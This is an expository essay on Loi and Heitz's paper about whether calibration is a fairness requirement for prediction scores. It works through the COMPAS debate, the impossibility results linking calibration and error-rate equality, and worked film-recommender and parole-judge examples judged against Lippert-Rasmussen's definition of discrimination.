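# Loi and Heitz on whether calibration is a fairness requirement

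## The two fairness measures, why they conflict, and what the paper means by "unfair"

*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), by the philosopher Michele Loi and the data scientist Christoph Heitz, is about scores that predict something about people, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. They argue that fairness requires such a score to mean the same thing in every group for some uses but not for others. An argument based on one example therefore does not generalise, whichever measure of fairness it supports.

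Loi and Heitz published the paper at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), held in Seoul from 21 to 24 June 2022. They argue from two invented cases, a film recommender and a parole judge, and from a definition of discrimination taken from moral philosophy. On 19 June they posted a revised version. In two footnotes, they state an assumption that the conference text left implicit and correct their expected-utility formula for situations where it does not hold. They also add a proof of the main thesis for those situations.

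### The COMPAS dispute

The two measures that Loi and Heitz compare became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe sells to American courts and corrections departments. It rates defendants from 1 to 10 by their risk of committing new crimes. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica alleged in its story *Machine Bias* that the tool was biased against black defendants. Its reporters had collected the scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

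The charge concerns errors. A *raw score* is the number a model gives a person, read as a probability of some outcome. A *coarse label* is the category a person gets when the raw score is compared with a threshold. ProPublica, for example, treated COMPAS scores of 5 and above as "higher risk". The outcome here is reoffending, so a false positive is a person with a high-risk label who does not reoffend. In a parole decision, that is a prisoner the judge keeps in prison who would not have reoffended if released. The *false positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders who get the high-risk label, and the *false negative rate* is the share of reoffenders who get the low-risk one. If both rates are equal across groups, the tool has *error-rate equality*, which the technical literature also calls equalized odds or separation.

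COMPAS's error rates were far from equal for black and white defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that, of 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest in two years, 805 had a higher-risk label, a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants the figure was 349 of 1,488, or 23%. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, at 48% compared with 28% for black defendants.

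The tool's defenders looked at how often people with a given score went on to reoffend. The *predictive value* of a high-risk label is the share of people with that label who reoffend, and by ProPublica's own count it was 59% for white defendants and 63% for black ones. Northpointe based its defence on the closeness of those two figures. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder from September 2016, compared rearrest rates at each of the tool's three risk levels. At low risk, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants had a new arrest, at medium risk 53% and 56%, and at high risk 73% and 75%. A given rating therefore corresponded to roughly the same rearrest rate in both groups, a property called *calibration*. The groups differed in their *base rate*, the share of each group with the outcome, which was 39% for the white defendants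 in the sample and 52% for the black ones.

ProPublica stood by its findings. Its reply quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that a system could look unbiased to the sentencing judge and biased to the defendant. This describes the two measures well. A judge wants to know how often people with a given score reoffend. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know their chance of being labeled high-risk anyway, and whether it would be lower for someone of another race.

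Some of the complaints about ProPublica's work had little to do with this choice. Flores and colleagues objected that Northpointe had built the recidivism scales for people already under supervision, while ProPublica had kept only pretrial scores and dropped those from parole and probation. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that an error in constructing the two-year data set had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error changes the predictive values but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main figures are more reliable than the ones its critics took from the same data. In all of these figures, "reoffending" means a new arrest, which depends on policing as well as conduct.

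### Three things called calibration

Writers on this subject use "calibration" for at least three conditions. Suppose a tool gives a score of 0.8 to many people in two groups of equal size.

Calibration over the whole population requires that 80% of the people who score 0.8 reoffend. That could be 90% in one group and 70% in the other, so the score would understate the risk in the first group and overstate it in the second. *Calibration within groups* requires 80% in each group, which rules this out. *Between-group calibration* requires only that the two frequencies match. If 60% of these people reoffend in each group, the score of 0.8 is too high by the same amount in both, and a judge who learned the true frequency would have no reason to read the score differently depending on the group.

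Loi and Heitz write about this last, weaker condition. It is also the only one we can check on COMPAS ratings as they stand, because a rating of 7 out of 10 is not a predicted frequency of reoffending. We can only check whether people rated 7 reoffend with the same frequency in both groups.

The condition applies to coarse labels as well as to raw scores, and a tool can satisfy it for one and violate it for the other. For example, suppose a tool labels people high-risk if they score above 0.5, everyone above that threshold scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and both scores are perfectly calibrated in each group. If half of one group's high-risk people score 0.9, the label's predictive value in that group is 75%. If only a tenth of the other group's high-risk people score 0.9, the label's predictive value there is 63%, so the label means something different in each group even though the raw scores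 mean the same.

It is easy to assume, wrongly, that calibrated scores guarantee equal predictive value of the label. Chouldechova (2016) made this mistake in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, one of the two papers that established the conflict between the measures. She corrected it in the February 2017 version, which separates the two conditions.

### Why the measures conflict

Her central result survives the correction, because it concerns the label's predictive value directly. It is a piece of bookkeeping about four numbers.

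Start with the reoffenders in a group. Their share of the group is the base rate, and the tool correctly flags a fraction (1 − false negative rate) of them. The predictive value then fixes how many false positives come along: for every correct high-risk label there are (1 − predictive value) / predictive value mistaken ones. Divide the mistaken labels by the number of non-reoffenders, whose share of the group is (1 − base rate), and the result is

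false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − predictive value) / predictive value] × (1 − false negative rate).

Now give two groups of 1,000 people the same predictive value, 70%, and the same false negative rate, 30%, but different base rates.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 350 | 140 |
| All high-risk labels | 500 | 200 |
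| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 150 | 60 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The tool's designers did not choose the difference between the groups in the last row. Once the second and third terms of the formula are equal across the groups, that difference depends only on the first term, which is four times as large in one group as in the other.

The same formula applies to ProPublica's counts. If the white defendants had had the same predictive value and false negative rate as the black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%, still far below the black defendants' 45%. Changing the threshold does not remove the conflict. Chouldechova found that the error rates remained unequal across the whole range of thresholds, including the stricter one that some critics of ProPublica preferred.

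She also calculated how the gap in false positive rates affects penalties under a simple policy that gives low-risk defendants a light penalty and high-risk defendants a heavy one. Among people who don't reoffend, the difference between the two groups' average penalties equals the difference between the heavy and light penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. So non-reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate get harsher penalties on average.

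Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for raw scores, without any threshold. They used average scores instead of error rates. One of their two "balance" conditions requires the mean score of people who have the outcome to be the same in both groups, and the other requires the same for people who do not. They showed that both conditions and calibration within groups can hold together only in two special cases.

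The core of the reasoning is short. If scores are calibrated within a group, the group's average score must equal its base rate, since every block of people with a score of 0.8 contains 80% reoffenders, and likewise for every other score. Write *b* for the base rate, *y* for the average score of reoffenders and *x* for that of non-reoffenders. Then *by* + (1 − *b*)*x* = *b*, which rearranges to

*x* = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × (1 − *y*).

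The base rate plays the same role here as in Chouldechova's formula. If reoffenders' average score, *y*, is 0.6 in both groups, then non-reoffenders' average score, *x*, is 0.4 in a group with a 50% base rate and 0.1 in a group with a 20% base rate. When base rates differ, both averages can be equal across groups only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0.

That is the first special case, perfect prediction, in which every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The second is equal base rates, where the first term is the same for both groups and the conflict disappears. Even a useless tool that gives everyone the base rate as a score then meets all three conditions. With coarse labels, calibration can fail even if only people who are certain to reoffend get the high-risk label. The predictive value of that label is then 100%, the false positive rate is zero, and the two groups can share a false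 negative rate of, say, 30%. But the low-risk label is not calibrated, because in the groups of the table, 23% of the people with that label would reoffend in one group and 7% in the other.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score that nearly satisfies all three conditions must be close to one of the two special cases, so settling for approximate fairness does not avoid the conflict. Their theorem holds for any method of assigning scores, so it applies to a human judge who estimates risks as well as to a program. However, it uses the stronger, within-group form of calibration. Chouldechova's formula needs only equal predictive values, so it applies more directly to the between-group condition that Loi and Heitz discuss.

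This mathematics does not settle which measure to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they are not recommending a resolution. Philosophers have since taken sides. Brian Hedden, for example, defends calibration. Chouldechova thought that some uses of risk scores call for equal error rates, even if that means giving up calibration, and she called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". If she is right, anyone arguing for either measure needs to explain what unfairness is.

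### What counts as unfair

Loi and Heitz supply one by stipulation. In their paper "unfair" means *prima facie* wrongful discrimination, in the sense of the Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who set out the concept in his book *Born Free and Equal?* (2014). (He later joined the COMPAS debate himself. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects calibration as a necessary condition of fairness.) On his definition an agent discriminates against one person in relation to another when five things are true:

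1. The first person has some property that the second lacks, or the agent believes so.
2. The agent treats the first person worse than the second.
3. The agent does so because of that difference, real or supposed.
4. The property is membership of a socially salient group, meaning one that shapes how people deal with each other across many areas of life.
5. There are many acts of this type, and they make members of the group, or some subgroup of it, worse off relative to others. It is also enough if many such acts would have this effect, or if the agent acts from animosity towards the group or from a belief that its members are inferior or should not mix with others.

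The fifth condition, the worse-off clause, is there because the first four count too many cases as discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen's example is a man who falls in love with another man but rejects him because he is a man. Sex is a socially salient property, and the rejected man fares worse than a woman would have, yet it seems strained to call this discrimination. Even if such rejections are common, they do not make men as a group worse off than others. The part about animosity includes cases that the worse-off requirement alone would exclude. A lone Catholic employer in a fiercely anti-Catholic Protestant society who refuses to hire Protestants out of hatred cannot make Protestants as a group worse off, but Lippert-Rasmussen still wants to count him as discriminating.

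The words "or some subgroup of it" matter because a practice can harm some members of a group while leaving the group no worse off on average. This can easily happen with risk labels, because a false positive harms only people who would not have reoffended, and a false negative benefits only people who would have. If the clause covered only whole groups, one person's undeserved release could offset another's undeserved detention. The subgroup wording means that a group's non-reoffenders can have a complaint of their own.

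Philosophers dispute several parts of the definition. Hellman (2014), in a review of *Born Free and Equal?*, doubts that Lippert-Rasmussen can exclude traits like freckles without already relying on a theory of what makes discrimination wrong. Ferracioli, also reviewing the book, describes a search committee chair who passes over the better candidate because he dislikes attached ear lobes. She thinks the candidate suffers discrimination even though people with attached ear lobes are not a salient group. Philosophers also dispute whether discrimination requires treating someone worse than another person. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an employer whose staff are all women fires one of them because she is a woman. This looks discriminatory, although there is no man on the staff whom he treats better.

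The dispute over freckles and ear lobes doesn't matter for race and sex, the groups at issue in the COMPAS debate and most debates like it. It is harder to say whether the third clause is met. COMPAS does not ask defendants about race, and a judge who follows its labels does not obviously treat anyone worse *because of* race, however unequal the results are.

The phrase "prima facie wrongful" also needs explaining because, as Ferracioli points out, Lippert-Rasmussen does not make group discrimination wrong by definition. He explains its wrongness separately, by the harm it does, and gives more weight to harm that falls on people who are badly off or deserving. Hellman reports that he nonetheless takes instances of discrimination to be at least prima facie wrong, and Loi and Heitz build on that presumption. A practice can therefore be unfair in their sense and still be justified on balance,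 perhaps because it prevents enough serious crime.

Loi and Heitz acknowledge that they chose to treat fairness as non-discrimination. They call this "a legitimate understanding" of fairness in debates about groups, which allows for others, and they consider only moral arguments for calibration and for error-rate equality. The paper does not cover rival criteria, such as giving the high-risk label to the same share of each group. The choice still affects their result because, except in cases of animosity or contempt, the worse-off clause makes a miscalibrated score suspect only if using it leaves someone worse off. Hellman herself thinks discrimination is wrong because of what an act expresses about people's standing, and a reader who agrees with her could find a score unfair without first asking who ends up worse off.

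## The film recommender: when miscalibrated scores make one group worse off

Loi and Heitz begin with people who use scores to make decisions for themselves. Ann and Bob get film recommendations from the same system. It gives each film a score between 0 and 1, which they both read as the chance that they will like it. The scores are calibrated for women, so Ann likes 80% of the films scored 0.8, but they are not calibrated for men, and Bob doesn't know this. Loi and Heitz conclude that the system discriminates against him. The outcome here is liking the film, so a false positive is a film that someone watches and dislikes.

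### What the scores are worth

A film the viewer likes is worth +1. A film the viewer dislikes is worth −1, because of the wasted time, and not watching is worth 0. If the chance of liking a film is *p*, the expected benefit of watching it is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

This is positive when *p* is above 0.5, so the best rule for both of them is to watch a film if the chance exceeds 0.5.

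How much Ann gains from the rule depends on which films are on offer. Loi and Heitz assume that her chances of liking them are spread evenly from 0 to 1. She then watches half the films. Her chance of liking each of those is 0.75 on average, so each is worth an average of 0.5 to her. Her average gain is 0.25 per film when the films she skips are included, and no other rule would give her more.

Bob follows the same rule, but he trusts miscalibrated scores. When the score and the true chance are on the same side of 0.5, he still makes the right decision. When the score is above 0.5 and the true chance is below it, he watches a film he should have skipped, and in the opposite case he misses a film he should have watched. Each of these mistakes lowers his expected benefit, and no error in the scores can raise it above Ann's 1/4.

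Loi and Heitz don't calculate how much Bob loses, but it is easy to do. Suppose men's scores are too high by 0.2, capped at 1. Bob then watches every film with a true chance above 0.3. If he watches whenever the true chance exceeds *t*, his average benefit is the integral of 2*p* − 1 from *t* to 1, which is *t*(1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.3 that is 0.21.

| Out of 1,000 films | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
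| Watched | 500 | 700 |
| Liked | 375 | 455 |
| Disliked | 125 | 245 |
| Average benefit per film offered | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Bob watches 200 more films than Ann and likes only 80 of them. His loss is (0.5 − *t*)², so small errors cause very little loss. Scores that are too high by 0.05 would cause him a loss of 0.0025, or 1% of Ann's benefit.

The loss also depends on Bob not knowing that his scores are miscalibrated. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, point out that someone who sees enough predictions and outcomes will work out what each prediction really means. If Bob noticed that he likes only half the films scored 0.7, he could raise his cut-off to 0.7 and do as well as Ann.

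Computer scientists had worried about cases like Bob's before. In *Beyond Parity*, Yao and Huang (2017) proposed a measure of "overestimation unfairness" for recommenders, because inflated predictions waste users' time and may waste more of one group's time than another's. They tested it on real 1-to-5 film ratings from 2,953 users. With a standard model, overestimation differed between women and men by about 0.15 points per film. The measure ignores direction, so we can't tell from it whether women's or men's ratings were overestimated more.

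### Is Bob a victim of discrimination?

Loi and Heitz go through the five clauses of Lippert-Rasmussen's definition in turn. Two need little argument, since Bob is a man and Ann is not, and sex is a socially salient property. They use the calculation to support the claim that the system treats Bob worse than Ann. They also use it to support the worse-off clause, together with the assumption that the system treats all men as it treats Bob and all women as it treats Ann.

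Bob has a complaint only because the clause compares him with women, and Ann gets more than he does. Without any scores, he would know only that he likes half of all films, and watching all of them or none would give him 0. Even the inflated scores are therefore worth 0.21 to him.

The remaining clause requires that Bob fares worse *because* he is a man. Loi and Heitz only assert that the scores are "gender-sensitive in their predictive quality", which restates the difference between Ann's scores and Bob's without explaining how it arose. In Yao and Huang's simulations, a model that never used gender still made unfair predictions when some kinds of user were rare in the data, or seldom rated some kinds of item. If Bob's scores are off for a reason like this, it is much less obvious that he gets them because he is a man. However, Loi and Heitz read the clause broadly enough to include indirect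 discrimination, where a rule unjustifiably makes it harder for a group to get some advantage. Bob's case might qualify on that reading, but they don't try to show that the rule is unjustifiable.

The rest of the argument depends on the link between miscalibration and benefit. There are three ways to test it. Loi and Heitz anticipate one in a footnote, but the calculations below are not theirs unless noted.

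### Miscalibration that costs nothing

An error in a score does no harm if it leaves the decision unchanged. Hu and Wu give an example with only two scores, 0.4 and 0.6. The outcome occurs 20% of the time after a 0.4 and 80% after a 0.6. Both scores are off by 0.2, as most of Bob's are, but a user with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing, because correcting the scores to 0.2 and 0.8 would not change any decision. So Loi and Heitz are too quick to say that a larger deviation from calibration means a larger loss. The loss depends on how often the score and the true chance fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and on how far the true chance is from the threshold when they do.

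They reply in a footnote that users have different alternatives. Someone with a good book, worth 0.5, should watch a film only if 2*p* − 1 exceeds 0.5, so *p* must be above 0.75. If there are many Bobs with different alternatives, they argue, an uncalibrated score will very probably make some of them worse off. This happens in Hu and Wu's example, where a Bob with the book sees a score of 0.6 and keeps reading, although the film's true chance is 0.8 and watching it would be worth 0.6.

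This reply is stronger than Loi and Heitz claim. Suppose men like a fraction *q* of the films scored *s*, where *q* differs from *s*. Then every man whose threshold lies between *s* and *q* makes the wrong decision about those films. If men's thresholds cover the whole range, any miscalibration hurts some of them, and harm to a subgroup counts under the worse-off clause.

This is a case of a general theorem: predictions are calibrated if and only if no user who trusts them, whatever the payoffs, could gain by swapping some actions for others in hindsight. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the theorem to work by Foster and Vohra in the 1990s. Hu and Wu used it to define a measure, the most that any user could gain from having the scores corrected. When payoffs range from 0 to 1, this measure lies between the square of the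 average error in the scores and twice that error.

In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) set a lower standard. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, who co-wrote the theorem on risk scores.) Users who trust the forecasts must do at least as well as they would by assuming the base rate every time, even though the forecaster does not know their payoffs. Calibrated forecasts meet this standard, but so do some miscalibrated ones. For example, a forecaster who predicts 25% for events that never happen and 75% for events that always do is badly miscalibrated, yet no user would do better with a constant forecast of 50%.

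A good average accuracy score does not give the same protection. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a forecaster who always predicts 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. The forecaster does better than a constant forecast of 50% on the usual squared-error measure. But a user who should act on any chance above 10% earns 0.3 per round by following the forecaster and 0.4 by assuming the base rate.

Bob passes the lower standard when his alternative is worth 0, since he gets 0.21 instead. He fails it if his alternative is an excellent book worth 0.8. He should then watch only films with a chance above 0.9, but the inflated scores lead him to watch everything above 0.7. This leaves him 0.03 per film worse off than if he had ignored the scores and read his book.

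The full guarantee is hard to check in practice. If a system gives every film a slightly different score, each score occurs only once, and in hindsight someone could match every score to its outcome. As Bairaktari and colleagues explain, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster then looks miscalibrated on any finite sample. They propose that users round the scores before acting on them. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, instead count only certain reinterpretations of the scores against the forecaster, for instance those that keep the scores in the same order.

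All of these results concern users who take scores at face value, so they support calibration *within* a group more than the between-group condition that Loi and Heitz defend. If women's scores were also too high by 0.2, between-group calibration would hold, and Ann and Bob would both get 0.21. Now suppose men's scores are too high by 0.2 and women's too low by 0.2. Between-group calibration fails, since a score of 0.5 means a chance of 0.3 for a man and 0.7 for a woman. Yet both still get 0.21, and varied alternatives make no difference, because the loss is 0.04 in each group at every threshold from 0.2 to 0.8. Loi and Heitz allow for exceptions under "very specific conditions", and this symmetry is a specific condition. But it shows that a score can mean different things for two groups without making either group worse off than the other.

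### Calibrated scores that are worth nothing

The reverse problem seems more serious to me​ than any such coincidence.

Loi and Heitz write that if Bob's scores are calibrated, his benefit is 1/4. That is true only if each film's score also equals the true chance that he will like it, which calibration does not require. Bob likes half of all films, so a system that scores every film 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for him. But this gives him no way to choose between films, so his benefit is 0.

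Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, discuss an extreme case of this, in which one group gets perfect predictions and everyone in the other gets 0.5. If Ann has the perfect scores, she watches exactly the films she will like and gains 0.5 per film, while Bob gains nothing. The scores are calibrated within both groups, and between-group calibration also holds because no score occurs in both. Yet the gap between Ann and Bob is 0.5, compared with 0.04 under the inflated scores, which would leave Bob better off.

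Calibration does give users what Gopalan and colleagues call "no surprises" and "no regrets". Users get the benefit they expect, and no other way of acting on the same scores would give them more. With the inflated scores, Bob expects 0.45 per film and gets 0.21, while with the constant score he expects and gets nothing. Neither guarantee depends on how informative the scores are.

One response is to require calibration in smaller groups too. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposes this after observing that a predictor can be calibrated for a group and still hurt its most qualified members. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) notes that if each group is a single person, only the best possible predictor meets this requirement. Garg and colleagues recommend adding information instead. They prove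 that making a calibrated score finer without losing any of its information never lowers the true positive rate or the predictive value, and never raises the false positive rate, when the share of cases selected is fixed.

They also warn that it can be impossible to tell why one group's scores are less informative. Men's tastes may be harder to predict, or the system may have lost more information about men. The second explanation supports a charge of discrimination much better than the first. None of this refutes Loi and Heitz, who claim that calibration is necessary for fairness to Bob, not that it is sufficient. But a company that calibrated its scores for men and women could not conclude from that alone that it was serving them equally well.

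### Can Bob lose out when error rates are equal?

Loi and Heitz also claim that Bob's kind of disadvantage can arise when false positive and false negative rates are equal for men and women. They imagine that people's only mistake is watching films they should have skipped, and that men and women do this equally often. Men's mistakes involve films with a true chance of about 0.1, and women's involve films with a true chance of about 0.4. A man then loses 0.8 on average per mistake, and a woman only 0.2.

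The costs are right, but the false positive rates are not equal. Loi and Heitz count a film as a false positive if the viewer's true chance of liking it was below 0.5, but by their own definition it is one only if the viewer actually dislikes it. Out of 100 films they count as false positives, men dislike 90 and women 60.

Suppose each group gets 1,000 films. Each group watches 450 films with a true chance of 0.8 and skips 450 with a true chance of 0.2. It watches the other 100 by mistake, and the true chances for these films are the ones Loi and Heitz describe.

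| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Liked films watched | 400 | 370 |
| Liked films skipped | 90 | 90 |
| Disliked films watched | 150 | 180 |
| Disliked films skipped | 360 | 360 |
| False positive rate | 29% | 33% |
| False negative rate | 18% | 20% |
| Average benefit | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Men are worse off, and their error rates are higher too. This is no accident of the numbers. Each liked film that someone watches adds 1 and each disliked one subtracts 1, so

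benefit = base rate × true positive rate − (1 − base rate) × false positive rate,

where the true positive rate is 1 minus the false negative rate. Medical statisticians use the same quantity, under the name "net benefit", to judge prediction models. In the formula given by Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, a threshold of 0.5 makes it true positives minus false positives, divided by the number of patients. If two groups have the same base rate and the same error rates, they must therefore have the same benefit.

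The original Bob's error rates also differ from Ann's. With scores inflated by 0.2, he watches 49% of the films he dislikes and misses 9% of the films he likes, while both figures are 25% for Ann. One could therefore detect the problem with his scores by comparing error rates as well as by checking calibration. His case shows that violating calibration can hurt people, but it gives no reason to prefer calibration to error-rate equality.

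When base rates differ, equal error rates leave the groups with unequal benefits. But so would perfect scores, since the group that likes more films has more to gain. An example of Hoessly's, adapted from patients to films, shows how misleading it can be to compare the groups' benefits. The scores are calibrated over the whole population but not within either sex. Men get an average benefit of −0.04 per film and women 0.64. Miscalibration lowers both averages by 0.04, because men watch films they should skip and women skip films they should watch. Correcting the scores would leave the gap of 0.68 unchanged, because women in the example like 84% of the films and men 16%.

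Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, found a related problem in medicine. Ordinary net benefit assigns a value of 0 to treating nobody in every group, although this policy is worse for groups with more disease. They therefore add each group's starting position to the measure and look at how a model changes it. In data on 477,558 people in Britain, a diabetes model that ignored ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian patients. Including ethnicity gave those patients a further benefit equivalent to about 32 fewer untreated cases per 10,000 people. This is a realistic counterpart to Bob's case, and it compares one group's benefit under two models rather than two groups that differ in other ways.

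A narrower version of Loi and Heitz's claim holds even with equal base rates, because their users have different alternatives. Suppose a third of the films have a true chance of 0.2, a third 0.6 and a third 0.8. Ann's scores are correct, while Bob sees 0.8 for both of the better kinds. At a threshold of 0.5, they watch the same films, with the same error rates and the same benefit. But if each of them has the book worth 0.5, Ann watches only the films with a chance of 0.8 and averages 0.53. Bob also watches those with a chance of 0.6 and averages 0.43, less than the 0.5 he would get from reading all evening. Equal error rates at one threshold don't protect users who apply another, and users choose their own threshold when a system gives them raw scores.

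## The parole judge: when labels can violate calibration without discrimination

Unlike a film viewer, a prisoner who comes up for parole can't choose the threshold, because a judge applies it. Loi and Heitz build their second case on this difference. The judge releases prisoners labelled low-risk and keeps those labelled high-risk in prison. The labels have equal error rates for men and women but are not calibrated across the two groups. Loi and Heitz conclude that the judge discriminates against nobody.

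Loi and Heitz stipulate that men and women reoffend at different rates and that the predictions are imperfect, so the impossibility results apply. The judge has no animosity towards either sex and thinks neither inferior, so the only remaining question is who ends up worse off, considering only the prisoners' welfare.

### How the labels come about

The judge starts with raw scores that are calibrated within each sex and applies different cut-offs to men and women. Loi and Heitz give no numbers, so here is an invented example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The judge denies parole to men who score 0.7 or more and women who score 0.4 or more.

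| Raw score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 350 (held) | 50 (held) |
| 0.7 | 100 (held) | 0 |
| 0.4 | 350 (released) | 250 (held) |
| 0.1 | 0 | 500 (released) |
| 0.05 | 200 (released) | 200 (released) |

Since the scores are calibrated, 40% of the people who score 0.4 would reoffend, and likewise for the other scores. Adding up the rows gives these totals:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
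| Would reoffend, held | 350 | 140 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Would not reoffend, held | 100 | 160 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| "High risk" is right for | 78% | 47% |

The low-risk label is not calibrated either, since 27% of the men with that label would reoffend and 9% of the women.

Loi and Heitz then assign one unit of harm to each prisoner whom the judge holds but who would not have reoffended, and none to anyone else. The expected harm to a non-reoffender is therefore the false positive rate, which is 20% for both sexes. (They call this the false negative rate because, in this part of the paper, they treat *not* reoffending as the positive outcome.) If neither sex is worse off, the worse-off clause is not met, and the judge does not discriminate.

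Lippert-Rasmussen, whose definition Loi and Heitz use, reaches a similar conclusion about hiring. In a case from his *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, 500 men and 500 women apply for a position. Past sexism has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men are qualified and only 20 of the women. The hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. Of the applicants it judges qualified, 162 of the 194 men (84%) are in fact qualified, but only 18 of the 66 women (27%) are.

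Lippert-Rasmussen sees no unfair bias in this, and an audit study, in which researchers send employers identical applications under male and female names, would not detect any. He considers several reasons for treating sentencing differently from hiring, such as the use of an algorithm or the state making the decision, and finds none convincing. He is confident that the same standard should apply to hiring and sentencing, but less sure that the answer is to stop requiring calibration in both.

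### Which prisoners belong in the average

In the conference version, Loi and Heitz claim that the judge's practice causes "the same average expected utility for men and women defendants". That is false if the average covers all the prisoners. The judge wrongly holds 100 of the 1,000 men and 160 of the 1,000 women, so the average harm is 10% for men and 16% for women. The false positive rates are the same, but more of the women are people whom the judge could wrongly hold.

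Loi and Heitz corrected this in the version of 19 June 2022. The harm is equal only if one averages over the prisoners who would not have reoffended, and they justify doing so by a principle called fair equality of chances. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, set it out in full. It requires that equally deserving people can expect the same benefit from a decision procedure, whichever socially salient group they belong to. "Deserving" is a placeholder for whatever justifies unequal treatment, such as need or past conduct. If *U* is the benefit, *J* is how deserving a person is, and *g* and *h* are any two groups, then

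E(*U* | *g*, *J*) = E(*U* | *h*, *J*) for every value of *J*.

Suppose the justification for keeping someone in prison is that they would reoffend, and the benefit at stake is the judge's decision. The principle then requires equal error rates. It compares women who would not reoffend with men who would not reoffend, regardless of how many such people are in each group.

Loi and colleagues support this with an example in which courts convict 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent White men. That seems unfair whatever share of each group is innocent. Averaging over everyone on trial can even make the White men look worse off. If half of the Black defendants and nine-tenths of the White defendants were innocent, the courts would wrongly convict 15% of all Black defendants and 18% of all White defendants. It would be odd to conclude that the White defendants were the ones treated unfairly.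 This is a good reason to average over non-reoffenders in the parole case too.

However, the principle does not specify what justifies holding a prisoner. Loi and colleagues also describe a company that lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 circuit and advises the riskier drivers not to. If everyone the company advises to race deserves to survive, and those who ignore a warning have no such claim, the same principle requires calibrated labels, meaning that people with the same recommendation must have the same chance of survival in every group. They admit that this moral theory is unusual and was chosen to show that the principle can require calibration. Anyone who applies the principle to parole must therefore argue separately that a prisoner's future conduct is what justifies detention.

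How Loi and Heitz count harm also matters. If prison harms everyone in it, including people who would have reoffended, the judge harms 45% of the men and 30% of the women, so men are worse off. Loi and Heitz accept that a different model of harm might lead to a different fairness requirement.

For readers who prefer to average over the whole group, the June version replaces equal false positive rates with the corrected condition that (1 − base rate) × false positive rate must be the same for both sexes. For men this is 0.5 × 20% = 10%, so the women's false positive rate must fall to 12.5%. If the judge still held 70% of the women who would reoffend, he would hold 240 women, 140 of them correctly. "High risk" would then be right for 58% of the women he held, compared with 78% of the men. With the scores in the example, he could reach 12.5% only by releasing some women who score 0.4. If he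 released 100 of them, chosen by lot, the label would be right for 50% of the women he held. The labels are uncalibrated in both versions, so the conclusion still holds after the correction, although equal error rates no longer guarantee it.

### The proof in the appendix

The June version also has an appendix with a general proof of this, but the proof has a gap. One step changes the distribution of scores among people with one outcome while keeping it fixed among people with the other, which is impossible if the score is calibrated. Among people who score 0.8, there must be four reoffenders for every non-reoffender, and at any score *s* the ratio must be *s*/(1 − *s*). The distribution of scores among non-reoffenders therefore determines the distribution among reoffenders.

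Loi and Heitz don't need this step, because they claim only that labels *can* violate calibration without making either sex worse off. One example is enough to show that, and the figures above provide it.

A stronger result follows from an equation in Benger and Ligett (2026), *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*. Let *m* be the share of a group that the judge holds, *p* the share of those people who would reoffend, and *q* the share of released people who would reoffend. Then

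base rate = *mp* + (1 − *m*)*q*.

If both labels are calibrated, *p* and *q* are the same for men and women. As long as *p* is greater than *q*, the judge must hold a larger share of men, because they have the higher base rate. He wrongly holds a share *m*(1 − *p*) of each group, so this share is also larger for men, unless *p* is 1 and he never holds anyone wrongly. For example, if *p* is 80% and *q* is 10%, he wrongly holds 11% of all men and 3% of all women. The gap is wider among non-reoffenders, since he holds 23% of the men and 4% of the women in that group.

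Loi and Heitz could therefore have made a stronger claim. On their model of harm, calibrated labels would always make men worse off in this case, whichever average one takes.

### Does the case only concern labels?

The raw scores in the example are perfectly calibrated, so someone who thinks fairness requires calibrated raw scores can accept everything so far and still say that the judge has not violated calibration. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes calibration by groups as a property of the risk score, independent of any later decision. If calibration is defined this way, the judge violates only equal predictive value, which depends on decisions.

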